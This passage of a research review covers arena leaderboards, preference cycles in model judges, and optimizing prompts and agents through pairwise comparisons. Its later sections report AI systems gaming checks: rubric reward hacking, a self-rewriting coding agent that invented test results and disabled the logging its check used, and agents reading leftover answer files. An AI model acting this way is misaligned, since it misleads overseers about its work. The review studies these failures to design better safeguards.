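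The versions may also differ in how much voters like them, in which case the best one keeps its advantage after any number of votes. Arena sees this as a benefit of testing, because it helps companies find their best models. Singh and colleagues see a risk that companies tailor models to the site's users without making them better in general. A company that can try 27 versions has more opportunity to do this than one that submits a single model, and new votes from the same kinds of users won't correct for it.

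Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Arena is defending its product. Many of the critics work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

Close rankings are fragile even without selection. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) showed that removing a few votes can change which models rank at the top.

### Arenas for whole agents

Judging an agent takes more work than judging a chat answer, because the output may be a long report with code and charts. On DSArena, a site for data analysis, users upload their own data and compare two complete analyses without knowing which models produced them. All the models run in the same harness. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,038 votes on 12 models over four months, and Claude Opus 5 came first. That is an average of about 31 votes for each of the 66 possible pairs, so the ranking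 relies heavily on indirect comparisons. Even if the opponents' ratings were known exactly, a typical model's rating would have a margin of error of about 37 Elo points either way.

Users preferred analyses that took longer and contained more figures and tables, even after Sun and colleagues controlled for which models were competing. The researchers also compared users' votes on 500 pairs with the verdicts of three model judges. Users chose the analysis with more figures 13% more often than the judges did, while the judges more often chose the one with more tool calls. An automatically designed agent could therefore rank differently depending on whether people or models vote.

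*DR-Arena* ranks agents that research questions on the web without using human voters. Its ranking of six agents correlated at 0.94 with the ranking from human votes on a similar leaderboard. With six agents and no ties, this means the two rankings differed only in the order of one neighbouring pair. Luck would rarely produce such a close match, but six agents are too few to show how well the method separates agents of similar quality.

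Arena's own leaderboard for agents, launched in June 2026, does without pairwise votes. Arena assigns models to sessions at random and takes five measurements from each session's trace and the user's reactions:

- whether the user marked the task as a success
- whether praise outnumbered complaints
- whether the agent carried out corrections successfully
- how quickly it recovered from failed commands
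- whether it tried to use tools that don't exist

For each measurement, Arena takes the average for sessions with a given model and subtracts the average across all models. Random assignment makes the sessions comparable, so users don't have to read two outputs for the same task. On 13 August, Arena (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 first, with a net improvement of 12.19% at $1.78 per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol second, with 10.86% at $1.38. The leaderboard drew on 1.8 million sessions.

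These measurements don't need opponents, but they depend on good definitions. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* explains that the original measure of how well agents follow corrections gave no credit for getting things right the first time, so an agent that made more mistakes had more chances to score. The measure of recovery from failed commands likewise excluded sessions without errors. Arena changed both definitions in autumn 2026, and many models' scores shifted after it corrected the recovery measure.

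### When preferences go in a circle

The Bradley-Terry model gives each candidate one rating and predicts the result of each match from the two candidates' ratings. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 60 of 100 matches. Every candidate has won 100 of its 200 matches, so the fitted ratings are equal and the model predicts a 50% chance for every pair. Yet A has an advantage over B that would be worth 70 Elo points if they were the only two candidates. More matches would narrow the confidence intervals but wouldn't correct the predictions.

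Comparing the predictions with the results for each pair reveals the problem. If every match were even, three results like these would have a probability of about 1 in 2,000 by a standard chi-square test. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) describes a method that separates the results into one part that fits a ranking and others that are circular. In this example, the part that fits a ranking is zero.

Such a cycle can arise even if every voter is consistent. Suppose that 60% of voters divide equally among three rankings: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. The other 40% toss a coin. Two of the three consistent groups prefer A to B, which gives A 40% of the total vote, and the coin tosses add 20%, so A beats B with 60%. B beats C and C beats A by the same margin.

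*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) similarly suggests that a single model judge may produce cycles because it applies different but coherent orders of preference on different occasions. Combining several criteria can also produce cycles. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters ranking models, and found widespread cycles. However, it searched many combinations of three measures for at least one cycle, so a particular combination may have none.

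Studies of model judges have found very different rates of cycles. A judge that picked each winner by coin toss would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible outcomes for three pairs are circular.

| Judge | Share of triples with a cycle | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 21–23% | Xu, Ruis and colleagues |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4–8% | Xu, Ruis and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 | 15.3% | *LFQA-HP-1M* |
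| Llama 4 | 12.2% | *LFQA-HP-1M* |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | *LFQA-HP-1M* |
| Four judges of summaries, after removing choices that depended on order | at most 1.7% | *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases* |
| JEV, comparing political texts | 0.8% | *JEV versus LLMs* |

The figures come from different tasks and definitions, so they can't be used to rank the judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) used long answers to questions, while *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) counted only triples in which the judge reached a decision on every pair. But GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate is close to what random choices would produce, and position bias affected more than 96% of the prompts it judged. Many apparent cycles may therefore come from judges that can't tell the outputs apart.

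GPT-4-Turbo also produced cycles on prompts where the order of the answers did not affect its choices, so position bias does not explain all of them. Its cycle rate was about 8% when all three models were similar in quality and 4% when they were far apart, which matters for a designer whose later candidates are often close variants. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased the number of cycles.

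Averaging over many prompts removes most of the problem. When each pair of answers was judged in both orders, Xu, Ruis and colleagues found no cycles in the overall results of their 20 models. Smaller departures from the Bradley-Terry model remained. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o were even in direct matches, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, so Bradley-Terry predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would also win 68% against Claude 3 Opus. It won 72%.

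*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) measured this kind of departure. The Bradley-Terry model implies that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A's win rate against C should be at least as high as both of those win rates. This held for 80% of ordered triples, while A usually beat C in 98%. The order of the items was therefore much more reliable than the size of the gaps between them.

### Who votes and what they ask

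A ranking can change when the mix of tasks changes, even if every candidate stays the same. Suppose that agent X beats agent Y in 70% of their matches on coding tasks, and Y beats X in 60% on writing tasks. If half the tasks are coding, X wins 55% overall. If only a quarter are, X wins 47.5% and Y takes the lead. The two agents are level when coding makes up a third of the tasks. A change in the voters would have the same effect if some people consistently preferred X and others Y.

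Real differences between topics can be much larger. Chiang and colleagues compared an early GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using a model as judge. GPT-4 won 97% of matches on programming games in Python but only 53% on film recommendations. These win rates correspond to leads of roughly 585 and 23 Elo points, though 30 prompts per topic are too few to measure either lead precisely. Chiang and colleagues also expected their voters to be mainly enthusiasts and researchers, whose prompts might not reflect professional use.

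In May 2026, Arena began to count votes from a new source. It had been turning 10% of ordinary chats with a single model into comparisons between two models. According to the changelog, these votes involve longer and harder prompts, more coding and more requests with detailed instructions. They also favour the model on the left and models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the chat. Arena corrects for these two biases by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry formula:

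P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(q_i − q_j + b·x)))

For position bias, x is 1 if i is on the left and −1 if it is on the right, and the program estimates b together with the ratings. If b is 0.2, the left-hand model would win 55% of matches between equally rated models, and the ratings no longer include that advantage. The same method can adjust for length or formatting, but someone must first decide whether voters who prefer a well-formatted answer are biased or are rewarding something useful.

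No such term can determine which mix of prompts is right. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) argues against relying on one overall ranking and proposes small sets of models instead. For a designer, the relevant mix reflects the work the agent will do, and votes on other people's tasks may favour a different candidate.

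## Improving agents through comparisons alone

A ranking orders candidates that already exist, but a designer also has to create the next one. It can do this without a ground-truth score if a judge can compare two outputs and explain which is better. The basic loop has four steps:

1. The current best candidate and a challenger attempt the same tasks.
2. A judge reads both outputs for each task, picks the better one and gives reasons.
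3. If the challenger wins, it becomes the current best. Otherwise the current best stays.
4. The designer reads the reasons and writes a new challenger.

Suppose an agent summarises council meetings for local residents. The judge might prefer the challenger's summary because it opens with the decisions, but note that it omits the date when new parking charges begin. The designer would keep the opening and add an instruction to include dates.

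This loop doesn't measure overall progress. Ten wins in a row mean that the judge preferred each version to the one before it. Since preferences can be circular, the latest version might still lose to the original, and only comparing those two directly would show that.

### Feedback Descent

*Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) applies the loop to anything a model can write as text, including prompts, drawings in code and chemical formulas. The method stores the current best version and a list of all challengers so far with the feedback each received, including the losers, because the reasons for a loss can be useful too. At each step, a model receives both, with instructions to fix past faults and keep what worked. The search ends after a set number of rounds or when several rounds in a row bring no improvement. By contrast, TextGrad revises the latest version using only the latest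 criticism, and GEPA keeps a pool of candidates.

A preference without reasons carries at most one bit. Lee, Boen and Finn give a mathematical argument for adding reasons. They assume that quality depends smoothly on d numbers. If a designer samples N versions at random and keeps the best, the expected gap between that version's score and the highest possible score shrinks no faster than N^(−2/d). With d = 20, halving the gap takes about 1,000 times as many samples. If feedback instead points towards improvement on average, each step removes a fixed fraction of the gap, whatever d is.

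They present this as motivation, not a guarantee for real text. Random sampling is also a weak baseline, because a designer can find a direction for improvement from preferences alone by making small changes and keeping those that win the comparison.

They tested three kinds of text, and a judge's opinion decided the winner in only one of them:

| Text | What decided the winner | What the feedback contained |
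|---|---|---|
| Drawings | GPT-5-mini | The judge's reasons |
| Prompts | Accuracy on labelled questions | Patterns in the questions each prompt got right or wrong |
| Molecules | A computed score | Chemical properties, similar known compounds and simulation results |

For the drawings, GPT-5-mini compared pictures of unicorns, robots, mushrooms and skylines in five styles. To limit order bias, it judged each pair in both orders, and a win counted only if the two verdicts agreed. After five rounds, the search's drawings were compared with drawings a model had produced directly from the judge's full rubric. The search won at least 80% of the comparisons in 19 of the 20 combinations of subject and style, and half in the remaining one. GPT-5-mini apparently judged these final comparisons too, so the result reflects its judgments, and people might have chosen differently.

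For the prompts, the designer received a statistical summary. A model proposed about 20 patterns for each of four groups of questions: those that only the old prompt got right, only the new one, both or neither. The program kept patterns with a strong enough association (p < 0.1 and some further conditions). With about 80 patterns, up to eight could pass a test at that level by luck, though the further conditions would remove some. The results were close to GEPA's with the same budget of runs:

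| Benchmark | Qwen3 8B: GEPA | Qwen3 8B: Feedback Descent | GPT-4.1 mini: GEPA | GPT-4.1 mini: Feedback Descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 62.3 | 60.0 | 69.0 | 68.3 |
| IFBench | 38.6 | 38.8 | 52.7 | 54.6 |
| HoVer | 52.3 | 60.0 | 51.7 | 57.7 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 91.9 | 90.9 | 94.5 | 85.7 |

The averages differ by about one point with Qwen3 8B and less than half a point with GPT-4.1 mini. This is a good result for a simpler method, but the preferences came from the labels.

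The molecules had to bind to one of six proteins while resembling a usable drug. A simulation estimated the binding energy, and a formula subtracted a penalty for poor drug-likeness. Feedback Descent averaged 9.91, compared with 9.46 for the best specialised method and 7.89 for TextGrad. For three of the proteins, it beat every molecule in a database of 260,155. Lee, Boen and Finn then varied the feedback:

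| What the designer received | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full feedback | 9.91 |
| Only whether the newest molecule was better | 8.17 |
| Nothing, with independent attempts | 8.13 |
| Feedback shuffled between molecules | 7.81 |

Preferences alone barely helped. Nearly all of the gain came from the accompanying text, which was mostly measurements, so the experiment is weak evidence of how useful a judge's opinions would be. The designer's instructions also listed earlier molecules in order of score, and each molecule's record included its score. In a further test, shuffling a quarter of the feedback did more damage than shuffling half for two of three proteins, which suggests that results vary a lot between runs.

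### Optimizing prompts without labels

Other groups optimized prompts without labels. *Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has the simplest design. A model reads the current best prompt and the answers it produced to three questions, looks for weaknesses and writes a new prompt. The agent's model answers the same questions with the new prompt. A judge then compares the two sets of answers four times in random order, and the method keeps the prompt whose answers the judge prefers. Each round takes eight model calls. The judge reports only its choice, so the model that writes the prompts has to find the faults itself.

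After ten rounds, the prompts averaged 66.9 on five benchmarks with GPT-4o mini. OPRO, the best of the methods that used labels, averaged 66.6, and the best hand-written prompting technique averaged 65.0. The gap to OPRO is too small to matter, but the search cost $0.15 per benchmark, compared with $2.71 to $13.14 for the methods that used labels. Xiang and colleagues accept that the judge has biases but argue that these don't affect the overall trend of the search.

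In *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026), a judge compares the outputs of two prompts, chooses a winner and explains why. The judge sees only the outputs, so a prompt gets no credit for instructions its outputs don't follow. A second model uses the explanation to rewrite the losing prompt. The new prompt joins a pool, from which the program draws the next pair at random. *PrefPO* also measured how often the judge was right and found that this depended on the task.

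| Task | Judge picked the better prompt | Average change per rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun puzzles, judge saw correct answers | 90% | +10.7 points |
| Pronoun puzzles, judge saw no answers | 45% | −5.4 points |
| Following precise instructions, no answers | 82% | +13.6 points |

The first two rows use 50 example questions. The puzzles ask whom a pronoun refers to, and the judge often couldn't tell which answer was right. Showing it more examples did not help. The instructions, such as using fewer than 200 words, are easy to check by reading the output. Singhal and colleagues also counted ties as correct, which raises the judge's figures.

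Even with a judge no better than chance, the search on the pronoun puzzles reached 67.7%, compared with 54.8% for a plain prompt and 81.8% for a search that used labels throughout. One likely reason for the gain over the plain prompt is that the search apparently still used labelled validation questions to choose the final prompt, which could pick a good one from a pool of mostly worse ones. The starting pool also included a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

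### Choosing which prompts to compare

A loop that discards the loser after one comparison can throw out a good prompt because of one wrong verdict. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) keeps a pool of prompts and treats each comparison as a duel. This is a dueling bandit problem, in which a program has to find the best option from noisy pairwise results using as few comparisons as possible.

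For each pair, the program keeps a probability distribution over the true win rate. If one prompt has won 3 of 4 duels, there is still a 19% chance that it is the weaker of the two (assuming that all win rates were equally likely at the start). After 30 wins in 40 duels, the chance is about one in a thousand. To choose the next duel, the program

1. finds the prompts that could still plausibly beat the most others,
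2. draws a random win rate from each of their distributions and picks the prompt with the most wins in this draw,
3. picks an opponent that it hasn't clearly beaten, again using random draws, and
4. records the results of the duel and updates the distributions.

The program keeps running duels between two prompts while it is uncertain which is better, and stops once the result is settled. The leader is the prompt that beats the most others, where beating a prompt means winning more than half of the duels against it. At intervals, a model writes variations of the leader, and these can replace the weakest prompts in the pool.

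This method found the most accurate prompt on 13 of 16 reasoning tasks, compared with three other label-free methods, including Xiang and colleagues'. On a task about geometric shapes, it scored 59.8%, while Xiang and colleagues' method scored 65.0%. When two prompts gave different answers on that task, the judge, Llama 3.3 70B, chose the correct answer only 59% of the time, compared with 85% and 89% on two tasks where the method did well.

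### A judge that is right 60% of the time

Suppose a judge compares two versions of similar quality and picks the better one 60% of the time. If its verdicts are independent, the probability that a majority of n verdicts is right (for odd n) is

P = Σ C(n, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(n − k), summed over all k greater than n/2

where k is the number of correct verdicts and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k out of n. The result is 68% for 5 verdicts, 85% for 25 and 98% for 101.

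What this means for the loop depends on how often the designer proposes a real improvement. Suppose one challenger in five is better than the current best and the other four are worse:

| Rule for accepting a challenger | Better ones accepted | Worse ones accepted | Share of replacements that are improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 60% | 40% | 27% |
| Majority of 25 verdicts | 85% | 15% | 58% |
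| At least 17 of 25 verdicts | 27% | 0.4% | 94% |

When a single verdict decides each replacement, nearly three quarters of the replacements make the agent worse. Requiring 17 wins prevents this but also rejects most of the real improvements. That may be worthwhile if challengers are easy to produce.

These figures hold only if the verdicts are independent, and verdicts from repeated calls to one model are not. Each call uses the same weights and usually the same instructions, so the same gaps in knowledge and the same preferences affect every verdict. Suppose a judge that favors longer outputs is right 90% of the time on half of the pairs, but only 30% of the time on the other half, where the longer output is worse. Its average accuracy is 60%. A majority vote of 25 calls would be right almost every time on the first half and about 2% of the time on the second, so overall accuracy would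 fall to 51%.

Wu and colleagues saw something similar when they ran duels among 20 fixed prompts for the geometry task. With a simulated judge that always chose the more accurate prompt, the best prompt took the lead by round 4. With Llama 3.3 as judge, the leading prompt stayed at about sixth to eighth place in accuracy, however many rounds they added. With a better judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which preferred the right answer 87% of the time, the search found better prompts than Xiang and colleagues' method.

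Comparing agents on different tasks is usually more informative than repeating a comparison on the same task, because a judge that misunderstands one task may understand the next. Using different tasks doesn't remove a preference that affects every task, such as a preference for length.

Independent noise can also limit a search. *Preference-based optimization from noisy pairwise comparisons* (Wang, Wang and Johansson, 2025) analyses a method that changes a system's settings slightly in a random direction, compares two noisy results and moves towards the better one. The paper proves that the method approaches a point where small changes no longer help, but only to within an error that depends on the noise. Near such a point, the real differences between neighbouring versions are small, so the results of comparisons depend increasingly on noise.

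### LILO: turning comments into preferences

A person who has compared two results can often say something that applies to many others. If a manager says that response time matters most as long as accuracy stays above 90%, this settles hundreds of comparisons at once. Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LILO*, use such comments in Bayesian optimization, the statistical method that HARBOR applied to pass rates:

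1. The program tests several combinations of settings and records the outcomes.
2. A language model asks the person questions, and the person answers in ordinary language.
3. The language model uses all the answers so far to label pairs of outcomes, marking which one the person would prefer.
4. A statistical model called a Gaussian process estimates how much the person would like each combination, and how uncertain the estimate is.
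5. The program uses the estimates and their uncertainty to choose the next combinations.

The language model only interprets the comments, while the statistical model selects what to try next and accounts for wrong labels. Kobalczyk and colleagues also tried letting the language model choose the settings. This often gave good early results but little improvement afterward.

LILO was tested on ten problems, such as designing a car body for safety and low weight. In early rounds, one comment per round helped as much as 8 to 16 direct comparisons or exact scores. This advantage shrank in later rounds as the other methods collected more data. The comments came from a language model that had a description of the true preferences, so they were probably clearer and more consistent than a real manager's.

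LILO adjusts a fixed set of settings and can't write new code. It would suit an agent design problem like choosing which of HARBOR's nine optional features to turn on, when people can describe a good result but can't score it.

### Tournaments among research ideas

Comparison suits research proposals because testing one can take months. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng et al., 2025) describes Google's Co-Scientist, a team of Gemini agents that propose, review and rewrite scientific hypotheses. A ranking agent compares hypotheses in a tournament and gives them Elo ratings. The system looks for patterns in the wins and losses, and other agents use those patterns to improve the hypotheses. Having the ranking agent stage a scientific debate improved the rankings and reduced its bias from the order in which hypotheses were presented.

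Across 203 research goals, later hypotheses had higher ratings than earlier ones. On 15 difficult biomedical problems, Co-Scientist's hypotheses eventually received higher ratings than the outputs of several other models and the experts' own best guesses. All these ratings came from the system's own judge, so they would rise if the hypotheses improved, but also if the agents became better at writing what the judge rates highly.

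Gottweis and colleagues therefore looked for outside evidence. Across 11 problems, experts who didn't know which system had written each hypothesis preferred Co-Scientist's on average. In laboratory tests, some of the drugs it proposed for acute myeloid leukaemia killed cancer cells selectively at realistic doses. Scientists worked with the system throughout, so these results don't show how much the tournament contributed. Testing some low-rated hypotheses in the laboratory as well would show whether the ratings predict success.

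*CytoCoScientist* (2026) uses ratings more cautiously. A model compares hypotheses on criteria such as scientific quality and testability, and the system tests the four highest-rated hypotheses in each round against patient data. A wrong rating wastes a test or delays a good idea, but the test determines whether the prediction holds.

### Grading instead of comparing

The AI Scientist, which Hu and colleagues cited for subjective tasks, grades each research paper separately. Its automated reviewer, based on GPT-4o, fills in a conference review form with strengths, weaknesses, numerical scores and a decision to accept or reject. The scores can be used to rank papers and the weaknesses to guide revisions, so the reviewer does both of the judge's jobs while reading one paper at a time.

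Lu and colleagues compared the reviewer's decisions on 500 papers submitted to a machine learning conference with the conference's own decisions. The reviewer's balanced accuracy, which gives accepted and rejected papers equal weight, was 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Human reviewers reached 66%, but on different papers at a different conference. The reviewer was thus about as good as people at predicting a committee's decisions, though those decisions are an imperfect sign of good research.

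Comparing candidates takes more judgments than grading each one once, but it may be worth the extra work. Wu and colleagues ran eight tests on open-ended questions, and in seven of them comparisons led to a better prompt than grades from 1 to 5 did. LILO also worked better when its language model labelled pairs than when it estimated a score for each outcome. Comparisons had hardly any advantage in TASTE, so the benefit may depend on the kind of work.

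### What the designers changed, and who checked the gains

None of these experiments let a designer rewrite a whole agent, including its tools and control code.

| Work | What the designer changed | Did people check the results? |
|---|---|---|
| Lee, Boen and Finn | Drawings, prompts and molecules | No |
| Xiang and colleagues | Prompts | No |
| Wu and colleagues | Prompts | 10 students compared answers to 20 questions |
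| Singhal and colleagues | Prompts | 16 employees rated the prompts, not the answers |
| Kobalczyk and colleagues | Numerical and other fixed settings | No |
| Gottweis and colleagues | Research proposals | Experts on 11 problems, and laboratory tests |

Feedback Descent came closest to designing an agent when it revised all the prompts of a multi-step program together, but it used labelled questions. Answer keys that the designer did not see support several of the other gains, and they are better evidence than a model's approval. For Wu and colleagues' open-ended questions, a model graded the outputs against reference answers. Writing and role-play tasks had no answer key, so Xiang and colleagues relied on GPT-4o to confirm that their prompts were better.

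On the 20 questions where the model judge had given the two answers different scores, the students in Wu and colleagues' study agreed with the judge 87% of the time on average. This agreement supports the judge's verdicts on those answers but doesn't show how much the new prompts improved answers overall.

Whole agents would be harder to judge, because their outputs are long and successive versions are often close in quality. Researchers could measure how much this matters by choosing tasks with correct answers but giving the designer only a judge's verdicts. They would use the answers once, at the end, to check whether the agent had improved.

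## How candidate agents can exploit logs and judges

Improvements that only a judge has confirmed need a further check, because a search can raise the judge's scores without improving the agent. This can happen without any candidate intending it, since the search keeps whatever scores well, whether the score comes from good work or from a flaw in the evaluation function.

Suppose 30 candidates differ in true quality, and the evaluation function gives each some undeserved credit, such as for neat formatting. If quality and undeserved credit are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, the highest-scoring candidate is on average 1.44 standard deviations above the mean in quality and 1.44 above it in undeserved credit. On average, then, half of its lead over the mean score is undeserved. Running every candidate more times reduces random error but not this error, which recurs in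 every run. The next round then starts from the winner, and a designer that reads the judge's reasons can see what raises the score.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an accident of this kind. An optimizer was rewriting the instructions of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, and a program kept the version whose ratings came closest to reference ratings. One revision replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained ratings, so the program recorded a 3 for everything. Because 3 was closer to the typical reference rating than the judge's usual 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The program therefore selected the broken instructions, a mistake that only a human audit caught.

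Such flaws let a candidate agent overfit the tasks used in the search, please the judge without doing better work, or produce a log that does not match what happened.

### Fitting the search tasks

Lee and colleagues used the same 89 TerminalBench-2 tasks for the search and the final test. They describe this as a discovery problem, where the aim is to find a harness that does well on one hard public benchmark. They point out that other developers also tune their harnesses to this benchmark, and that it is so small and expensive that setting tasks aside would have weakened the search.

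The checks of the code for leaked task details can find a copied file name or answer, but not a choice that is worded generally and survived only because it suited these tasks, such as a time limit or the list of programming languages that the harness looks for. Collecting information about the computer before the first model call is sensible anywhere, but the tasks that improved all need specialised software, so the gain on other work depends on how often it needs such software.

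The designer's log also contains references to results from a separate earlier search. The designer's harness had to beat Terminus-KIRA, a hand-made harness whose developers had also tuned it to the benchmark. That tuning makes the comparison fairer, but both harnesses may do worse on new tasks.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues did split the benchmark's later version, into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for validation and 34 for the final test. They used a different search method, Agentic Harness Engineering. With three models, the new harnesses changed the success rate on the test tasks by +1.2, 0 and −1.4 percentage points. One test task is worth about 3 points, so this experiment could not have detected a gain as small as 1.7 points, the margin by which Lee and colleagues' harness beat Terminus-KIRA.

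### Pleasing the judge

The clearest evidence comes from reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights instead of its harness. The model answers questions, a judge scores the answers against a rubric, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge from another company, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the model's answers to a separate set of questions. At first both judges' scores rose. After about 240 steps, the stronger judge's scores peaked at 31% and began to fall, while GPT-4o mini's kept rising to 72%. With science questions, the stronger judge's scores fell by about 22 points from their peak. Greater strictness would lower the stronger judge's scores throughout, so it can't explain why they fell while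 GPT-4o mini's rose.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of the model's new credit was undeserved. Every 25 steps, three leading models from different companies checked the rubric items for which the model had just begun to receive credit. The table shows the share that all three rejected.

| Judge used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
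|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a more accurate judge | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The better judge reduced the problem, but it could not make up for gaps in the rubric. After training with it, the model covered more of the listed points, and judges that used the rubric preferred its answers to the untrained model's. Judges without the rubric had the opposite preference because they found the trained model's answers less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

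Changing only a prompt can have a similar effect. In one of Wahi's searches, the optimizer made an agent phrase its explanations the way a judge favoured. The judge then accepted 80.0% of the explanations, up from 23.1%, but the agent identified defects no more precisely than before. The test sets for this kind of work had fewer than 20 cases each, so the exact size of the increase is unreliable.

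Some judges may lead to narrower prompts than others. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) compared prompts optimized for a strict judge with those optimized for a lenient one. The prompts optimized for the strict judge were more case-specific and carried over less well to the other judge.

### Logs of things that did not happen

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a coding agent that rewrites its own code. A model reads the logs of the agent's failed runs and suggests an improvement, the agent makes the change, and a benchmark scores the new version. Hu, Lu and Clune, who wrote the paper with two others, had suggested in 2024 that designers read logs.

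When its context became very long, the agent sometimes wrote a command and an invented result as ordinary text without running anything. In one log, it reported that six tests had passed, although it had run none. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the developers' account for general readers, explains that such logs became part of the agent's context, so the agent later treated its changes as tested. A designer that trusted the log would also treat them as tested.

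Zhang, Hu and colleagues then had the system try to fix this problem, scoring each version up to 2 points for avoiding invented tool use and making real tool calls. One version reduced the problem and scored 1.67. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two rounds of changes without solving the problem. Its new code no longer produced the records that the check relied on, despite an instruction to leave them alone. Zhang, Hu and colleagues noticed because the system stores every code change, which let them see which edit had produced the score.

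Rewarding agents for how their traces look may make the traces less faithful, because an agent can earn the reward by changing how it describes its work without changing the work itself.

### Keeping logs out of the candidate's reach

If the program that executes the tools also writes the log, a candidate can't alter the log by rewriting its own code. Comparing the candidate's claims with the log would expose an invented test result, because the log would contain no test command. Meta-Harness already keeps its evaluations similarly outside the designer's control.

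None of these groups measured how many false logs an outside record prevents. The Darwin Gödel Machine offers indirect support for separation, because versions that defeated the check were more common when the agent could read the checking code. But hiding the check gives an honest designer less information about why a candidate failed.

The expected answers need the same protection. Some of Wahi's agents could open files left over from earlier evaluations, which contained the answers. On a set of 47 contract tasks, an agent with access passed every one. It passed 68.1% without access to the files or any other tools. The perfect score was suspicious because a mistake in one task's expected answer had made that task impossible to pass honestly. Wahi now deliberately adds an impossible task to each test set. This takes little effort, but it won't expose a candidate that cheats only on other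 tasks.

Isolation takes engineering work and can change what the test measures. Some of Wahi's agents kept trying to call tools they no longer had, and only the second instruction written to stop them worked. Even a trustworthy log shows only that a command ran, so someone still has to decide whether the command tested the right thing.

### Held-out tasks

Held-out tasks can show that a gain is limited to the search set. In text classification, the held-out score of Lee and colleagues' chosen harness was about 8 points below the best score in the search, though the held-out texts may also have been harder. In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), the final agent's test score was below the best validation score from its search in 115 of 162 runs, though choosing the highest of several noisy scores would also produce this pattern. Ding and colleagues found 21 significant gains on search sets, but five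 of these came from harnesses that did worse than the original on held-out tasks.

Ding and colleagues also gave the designer average scores on validation tasks during the search, but this did not reliably prevent overfitting. In a maths benchmark, the same answer choice was often correct, and different search methods exploited this. The same exploit would also raise scores on held-out questions built in the same way.

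Two papers use broader tests. *Bad Genius* (2026) changes the test procedure while keeping the tasks valid, then checks whether the gain remains. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) searches for a harness using a mix of tasks from five benchmarks, then tests it on five others.

Memorised material can raise scores even on held-out tasks. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) reports that the best prompt from its search contained content from the answer keys. On 100 held-out tasks, the agent scored 0.684 with the original prompt and 0.767 with the best one. After the researchers removed the memorised content, it scored 0.731, so more than half of the gain remained.

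The model that diagnosed failures for the Darwin Gödel Machine had access to the benchmark's private tests, but Zhang, Hu and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes and found no sign of memorised solutions. In a separate experiment, a version improved using only Python tasks also did better in Rust, C++ and Go.

Holding out tasks leaves fewer for the search, and small held-out sets give imprecise results. Wahi reports that a prompt improved by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones, and considers such similar gains unlikely to be a coincidence. But a 10.5-point gain on 19 cases amounts to two cases, and rerunning an unchanged test often changed the result by one case. A held-out set also becomes less useful with repeated use, because developers who see a poor result, change the search and test again are using the held-out tasks to choose agents.

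### A second judge that the search never uses

Scores from a second judge can show when candidates start to exploit the first, as Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores did in Yang, Guo and colleagues' experiment. They can also show that a gain is not specific to one judge. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, the web-research agent gained 0.069 on 12 held-out tasks when scored by the judges used in the search, and 0.129 when scored by Claude Opus 4.8, which comes from another company. Wu and colleagues had judges from other model families re-mark the answers from ten of their own prompts and ten from Xiang and colleagues' method, and every judge still scored Wu and colleagues' prompts higher.

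The results for the meme-explaining agent in *MemeMind* were similar. Yang, Wang and colleagues screened its new instructions for copied answers and tested them on held-out examples. On non-English memes, the smaller of their two models beat the strongest competing method by 22.0% when judged by GPT-5 and by 24.4% when judged by Gemini 3 Flash.

These results are consistent with the findings from reinforcement learning. The judges used by Wu and colleagues and in *MemeMind* compared answers with references, and the judges of the web-research agent checked whether sources supported its claims. Such checks make it harder to raise a score through style alone. Prompt searches also usually try far fewer versions than reinforcement learning produces over hundreds of training steps.

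Yang, Guo and colleagues used the stronger judge in *Rubric Dropout* only at intervals because it cost at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o mini. A second judge also stops being independent once its scores help choose the winning agent. Mahmoud and colleagues' results show that using another model with the same rubric won't reveal what the rubric leaves out, so at least some second opinions should come from judges without the rubric.

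### Human checks on a random sample

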